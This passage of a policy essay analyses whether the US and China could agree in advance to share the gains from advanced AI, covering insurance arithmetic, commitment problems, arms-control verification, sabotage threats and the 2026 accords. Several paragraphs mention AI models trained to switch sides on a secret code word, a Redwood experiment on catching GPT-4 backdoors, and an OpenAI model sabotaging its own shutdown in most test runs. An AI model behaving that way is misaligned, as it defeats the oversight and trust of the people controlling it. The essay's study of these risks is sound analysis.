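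Plan A is detailed, but it leaves much of the division to later bargaining. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling international disputes short of countries destroying each other's computers. In one scene the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives way. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that even this loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the present. That is a reasonable defence of the slowdown but a weaker defence of how the gains are divided, because the parties will compete for clout if clout decides who gets what. The critique of the epilogue notes that the plan's supplement recognises this danger.

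The leader would also have to give up a great deal. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but are also the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. Like Shulman's 2024 example, Plan A combines limits on AI development with sharing, but it seems to have come from the AI Futures Project's own forecasting.

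### Dividing the future before anyone owns it

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes the fullest case for great powers agreeing in advance how to divide the gains. It gives a more detailed version of the insurance argument described earlier, and its main text doesn't cite Shulman. In its example, the United States and China each start with 10 units of resources. One will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to seize control of almost everything, and end up with 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1. Both value every tenfold increase in their resources equally. If each is equally likely to win, the race is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an even split would give each 5,000.

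The next table shows the smallest share each side would accept at different odds. The rest is the surplus, which they can divide however they like.

| Chance that the United States wins | Least it would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 0.02% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 9% |

An even split suits both sides as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. Above that, a deal is still possible, but it has to favor the likely winner more as that side's chance rises.

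Forethought argues that a laggard would be mistaken to wait for its luck to improve in the hope of better terms, because waiting shrinks the surplus on average. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, which makes the surplus 84% of all resources, and news over the next year is equally likely to move that chance to 70% or 90%. The surplus would then become 94% or 60%, an average of 77%, so both sides can gain by settling now. The leader has some reason to hold out, since its bargaining position improves on average, but the laggard can offer it a larger share of today's surplus for signing early.

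Overconfidence can still rule out a deal. If each side is 95% sure of winning, each will demand 63% of the total, and both demands can't be met. Forethought's example also assumes that each side values every tenfold increase in its resources equally. To a state that always values twice the resources twice as much, an even split is worth no more than a gamble at even odds. Such a state would only have a reason to share if the race itself were dangerous, and the example leaves that danger out.

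Forethought adds a moral argument. A world with at least two centres of power gives people alternatives, whereas a single autocrat could impose one set of values on everyone. And parties that don't know who will win may choose terms that are good for whoever loses. Forethought compares this to the "veil of ignorance" of John Harsanyi and John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.

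The veil of ignorance covers only countries with a real chance of winning the AI race. Most countries already know that they won't lead in AI, and two great powers could divide all future resources without asking them. Shulman and Armstrong's phrase, "all powers", is much more inclusive.

### The danger of fixing bad terms for good

Forethought has also published much of the case for waiting. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that an intelligence explosion would bring a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions. *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary and delaying decisions about space. Dividing up the future early looks like the opposite of this advice.

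The 2026 essay takes that objection seriously. The deeper worry is that a party will later see that it reasoned poorly when it signed. Losing out is not in itself a reason for regret, since one side of any insurance contract ends up losing. But a government might sign away resources because it can't yet imagine a use for them, or because it followed AI advice it didn't understand. Its values might also change. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation, sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with the wealth. A poor country could similarly sell its claim on future AI income for very little.

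One remedy is to agree in stages. The first agreement might cover only resources that will be useful within about twenty years, with a promise to negotiate again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. However, whoever is stronger at the review can demand better terms. If both sides expect this, they may race to be stronger, and the agreement loses much of its purpose. A review is safer if it can change how the parties manage their shares but can't reduce the loser's minimum.

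The parties could also agree that some future AI model may cancel the deal if it judges that they reasoned badly when they signed. The model would have to distinguish bad reasoning from bad luck, because every party that loses out will say it was deceived or confused. Both sides would also have to trust the model, a problem Shulman discussed in 2024.

Reserving most of the future for later looks more robust. Forethought suggests that society might let individuals stake no more than, say, 10% of their eventual claims, and the same limit could work for states. In the example with 10,000 units, if the two powers split only a tenth of the total in advance and the winner takes the rest, the loser gets 500 units instead of 1. At even odds, each side's position is then worth about 2,200 guaranteed units instead of 100. So a limited deal can provide much of the insurance. It does less to reduce the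 incentive to race, since the winner still gets nineteen times as much as the loser.

Plan A considers releasing 10% of space resources at first, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. The critique of its epilogue would also forbid people to sell their shares. That would have prevented the Russian outcome, but it would block some trades that help both sides.

Countries outside the negotiations need a share reserved for them, and an early deal can reserve the most. If the United States and China are equally likely to win, they could set aside half of everything for the rest of the world and still have 2,500 units each, though either would accept little more than 100. Once one of them has a 95% chance of winning, they can set aside at most 37% before one side prefers to race. They might set aside nothing, because outsiders who can't threaten to win have little to bargain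 with.

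## Could such a deal be enforced, and would rivals sign it?

A promised share of the gains changes how a party behaves only if the party expects to get it. A party could *defect* (break the agreement) by racing in secret while pretending to hold back, or by winning and then refusing to hand over the promised share. Inspectors may be able to catch a secret project, but they can't stop a winner from openly keeping everything.

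### Winning and refusing to pay

Such a deal faces a *commitment problem*. By the time the winner has to share its gains, it may be powerful enough to ignore the other parties and have little reason to keep its promise.

Doubts about payment do harm long before then. In the earlier example with two teams and a lead of 0.2, giving the winner 5/9 of the prize and the loser 4/9 let the leader take every precaution. If the laggard thinks there is a 50% chance that whichever team wins will keep everything, it expects 2/9 of the prize from losing (half the promised 4/9) and 7/9 from winning (the average of 5/9 and the whole prize). The same formula gives a safety level of 0.2 / (1 − 2/7) = 0.28, so the chance of catastrophe is 72% instead of zero.

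| Laggard's estimate of the chance that a winner pays | Leader's safety | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff of a leader that does pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.20 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.16 |
| 75% | 0.40 | 60% | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 40% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.93 | 7% | 0.52 |
| 100% | 1 | 0% | 0.56 |

Most of the benefit comes from the last few points of trust. An honest leader is actually worse off signing unless the laggard puts the chance of payment above about 69%. A bigger promise doesn't fix this. At even odds of payment, the leader would have to offer eight ninths of the prize to make complete safety possible. An honest leader would rather lose than win on those terms, while a dishonest one would sign happily. (These figures are an illustration, like the example they extend.)

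A winner could more freely refuse to share its gains if it could disarm its rivals. Shulman and Armstrong thought that a lead of many technological generations might make this possible. James Fearon doubts it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An attacker could not test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks. If Fearon is right, the losers would stay independent whatever the winner had promised, and independence is what a frightened state wants most. But their nuclear weapons would do little to enforce payment, because no government is likely to start a nuclear war over an unpaid tenth of another country's AI income.

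In the same collection, Karl Mueller writes that rewards between rivals work best when they are "ongoing but conditional on good behavior". Such rewards give the recipient a reason to behave, but they do not bind the giver to continue them once it no longer needs anything from the recipient.

Another possibility is to build the terms into the AI systems. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that states developing AI together under a treaty should want to be sure the AI will keep to the agreed terms and not betray the project for one member. When discussing coups, Shulman added that AI systems that refuse an illegal order are no use if they then let somebody illegally reprogram them. Shulman does not apply this to payments, but it could bind a dominant state far better than a treaty, because the state's own AI workforce would refuse to help it withhold the losers' share.

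But the losers would have to be able to check the systems, which Shulman thinks is very difficult at present. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret code word and then switch sides. Exchanging source code isn't enough, since people have managed to hide vulnerabilities in open-source software that anyone can read. A full record of how the developer made the system helps, because it gives a saboteur more chances to slip up. Shulman wants governments to fund research on this, and they have selfish reasons to do so. The US military, for example, should worry about a contractor who could take over its weapons with a code word.

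### Racing in secret

*Verification* is how each party checks that the others keep the agreement. Shulman and Armstrong thought it would take "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout every member's territory. Inspectors would have to find a covert project before it succeeded, since an intelligence explosion could put the violator beyond the reach of sanctions.

States have seldom accepted monitoring this thorough. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in, so fear of cheating cannot fully explain this reluctance. But inspectors also learn things that would be useful in a war. Sometimes no level of inspection can expose cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring side would do better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned.

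They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War, even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The outside world was never reassured, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. Limits on large warships did better because spies could count the ships. Most Cold War agreements covered only weapons each side could monitor from outside.

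In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that agrees not to arm gets better terms for as long as it complies. A share of the gains is a similar incentive, and a bigger share can make up for weaker monitoring, but only to the extent that the gains from cheating allow. Suppose a successful cheat takes everything, a failed one gets nothing, and we ignore the danger of the race itself. A state then needs a share at least as large as its chance of getting away with cheating. Two rivals with a 30% chance each can both get enough, but if each has a 60% chance, they would need 120% of the gains between them, so no division can give both a reason to comply.

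AI looks like an especially hard case. In another chapter of the collection edited for RAND, a policy research organisation, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian AI are almost indistinguishable and both are spread throughout the economy. Inspections could expose algorithms, training data and military plans. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to use distinctive hardware or safety protocols, so that outsiders can recognise it. This might help with drones, but it would do little about an intelligence explosion, which could begin in an ordinary company's research department.

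### What inspectors could monitor

Hardware is the most promising thing to monitor, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty on this basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, and runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would have forbidden the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations.

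Nobody could keep more than 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips and check whether their owners were training new models or only running existing ones.

This deal is much stricter than Shulman's because it would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. But an agreement on pace would need most of the same enforcement measures. Scher and colleagues think their plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, though they warn that new methods could weaken it. Better algorithms let developers do more with less computation, so the coalition would also have to restrict research, and a few people working on an algorithm are much harder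 to detect than a data center. Tamper-resistant chips that report how their owners use them would make inspections less intrusive, but the coalition would still have to develop them. Scher and colleagues also accept that verification could leak sensitive information, the same problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

AI might help prevent the leaks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that an AI verifier could examine a project's code on site and report only whether it complies with the rules. They call this speculative. Both sides would also have to trust that the verifier had no hidden loyalties.

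### Shulman's answers and their limits

In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems might make enforcement manageable. If those systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, the powers could use them to enforce safety rules and "go slow" on later steps. This could stop others from racing in secret. But under a deal to share the gains, those same powers would be the ones who had to share, and no one else could force them to.

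Shulman's later answers are meant to help the parties trust each other earlier. AI advisers could tell both sides whether a deal was sound if both sides believed them, but a laggard cannot easily check the leader's model, and the leader won't want to hand over that model because its bargaining power comes from it. Shulman suggests that the laggard use its own weaker models to cross-examine the leader's stronger one. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so a weaker model might catch a stronger one lying if both have to follow strict rules of evidence.

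Shulman mentions an experiment in which researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 write programs with hidden backdoors, then tested ways of getting correct programs without letting any backdoors through. He says they made some progress but did not fully succeed. Catching a backdoor in a short program is also much easier than catching a superhuman negotiator working for a rival state. Shulman claims only that the method might work for some critical questions.

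In the interview with Patel, Shulman preferred repeated, visible compliance to a single bet. If both sides can see each other holding back, each can keep doing so until the other stops. This strategy, known as tit for tat, works only if there is a next round, because a party that can win outright by cheating once has nothing to fear from retaliation. Each step therefore has to be small enough that no single violation decides the race, perhaps with a limit on AI capabilities that rises a little at a time.

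Shulman also thinks evidence of danger would build trust, because a government can infer what its rival wants from the situation the rival faces. If experiments showed that advanced AI systems were planning a takeover, each side would want to slow down and would expect the other to want the same. Shulman thinks averting even a 10% risk of disaster would clearly justify spending a year or more on a transition that could otherwise take months.

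By the same reasoning, an agreement becomes fragile once it starts to work. As safety improves, Shulman says, people may round a 1% or 0.1% risk down to zero and go ahead. In the earlier example, where a cheating state has a 90% chance of winning, suppose the risk of catastrophe falls from 20% to 1%. Cheating then becomes worthwhile once the state values winning about 1.1 times as much as cooperating, rather than 1.4 times. A promised share helps because it still insures a party against losing after the danger has faded, but it won't keep a party in the agreement once that party is confident of winning.

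### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject this approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that China wants controls on AI because it is behind and intends to cheat, and that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party made sure its own side ignored it. They compare the cheating they expect to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control treaties.

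Dodge and Hochberg also think verification is impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack without any change that an inspector could count. They think sharing would make matters worse. Atoms for Peace, the programme that O'Keefe took as a model, spread technology and trained staff that sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

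Their warning about cheating is reasonable, but their own policy also depends on tracking chips. They report that Singapore charged three men who had allegedly concealed the true destination of servers, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations had sought restricted chips through cloud services. Export controls will fail too if governments cannot track chips, and being able to track them is a large part of what a treaty needs. Coe and Vaynman argue that with good enough monitoring, it doesn't matter whether the other side would like to cheat, so a treaty doesn't have to rest on Chinese goodwill.

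Dodge and Hochberg cite independent estimates that America will lose about half its hold on these supplies in five to ten years. A leader whose advantage is running out has good reason to bargain while it still has something to offer. Dodge and Hochberg also cite tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when researchers had not told it to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they had. They take this as a sign that controlling the spread of AI is important, but they do not explain why it is then safe to go as fast as possible. Their position makes sense to someone who thinks the risk of accidents is tiny, but it doesn't answer Shulman's argument, which starts from the possibility that a race kills everybody, including the winner.

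Skeptics have a stronger case when they doubt that the winner would share its gains. No inspection today can show what a dominant China or a dominant America would do with those gains in twenty years.

### Threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues share some of this pessimism. They write that states will break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force. They propose relying on *mutual assured AI malfunction*, in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. Rivals could start by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then openly attack computers or power stations, and finally bomb data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this position by default, because it is cheap to attack a data center and very expensive to protect one. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and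 raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

This would avoid the commitment problem because nobody would win, so no winner would have to keep a promise to share the gains. But a state must detect a rival's project before it can sabotage it, so secret racing is as much of a problem as it is under a treaty. The state must also make its threat in time, and a fast intelligence explosion might leave only months. Mueller points out that America's AI industry is large, scattered and privately owned, so making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be hard even if the US tried. A few cyberattacks may not do the unacceptable damage that a few nuclear warheads can. A leader might also misread a limited attack as the start of a war.

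Sabotage would also fail to settle how the gains are shared. At best it produces a stalemate in which each side stops the other from getting too far ahead, and everyone waits for the benefits. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that the threat of an attack would give states leverage to demand inspections. The threat could therefore support a deal by letting members punish secret racing before the violator became too strong. Plan A uses a similar threat by putting each country's data centers within the other's reach. A promised share of the gains would then give the parties a reason to want the deal to survive, which fear of sabotage alone does not.

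### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

The main AI agreements of autumn 2026 have no reported terms for dividing the gains from AI. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord. *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary pledge, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, but the United States and China did not. The Paris Call promises outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026).

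Talks between America and China matter more for Shulman's proposal. Shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said an agreement between the two countries would be "like a one-page document". *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) was much less hopeful. The two governments had held no official talks on AI since 2024, and American officials who had wanted a separate round on AI before the visit had to fit the subject into trade negotiations.

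At the summit, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep humans in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that humans should make the major military decisions, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

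An incident channel could provide a little of the repeated, visible cooperation that Shulman wants, if both countries use it honestly. But it would not limit the pace of AI development, and the United States would have to give up the most under such a limit. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The two governments have come closest to discussing how to share the gains in their descriptions of the dialogue's purpose. The White House and Chinese State Council statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) both describe it as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". That wording would let either side raise the subject, but it commits neither to sharing anything.
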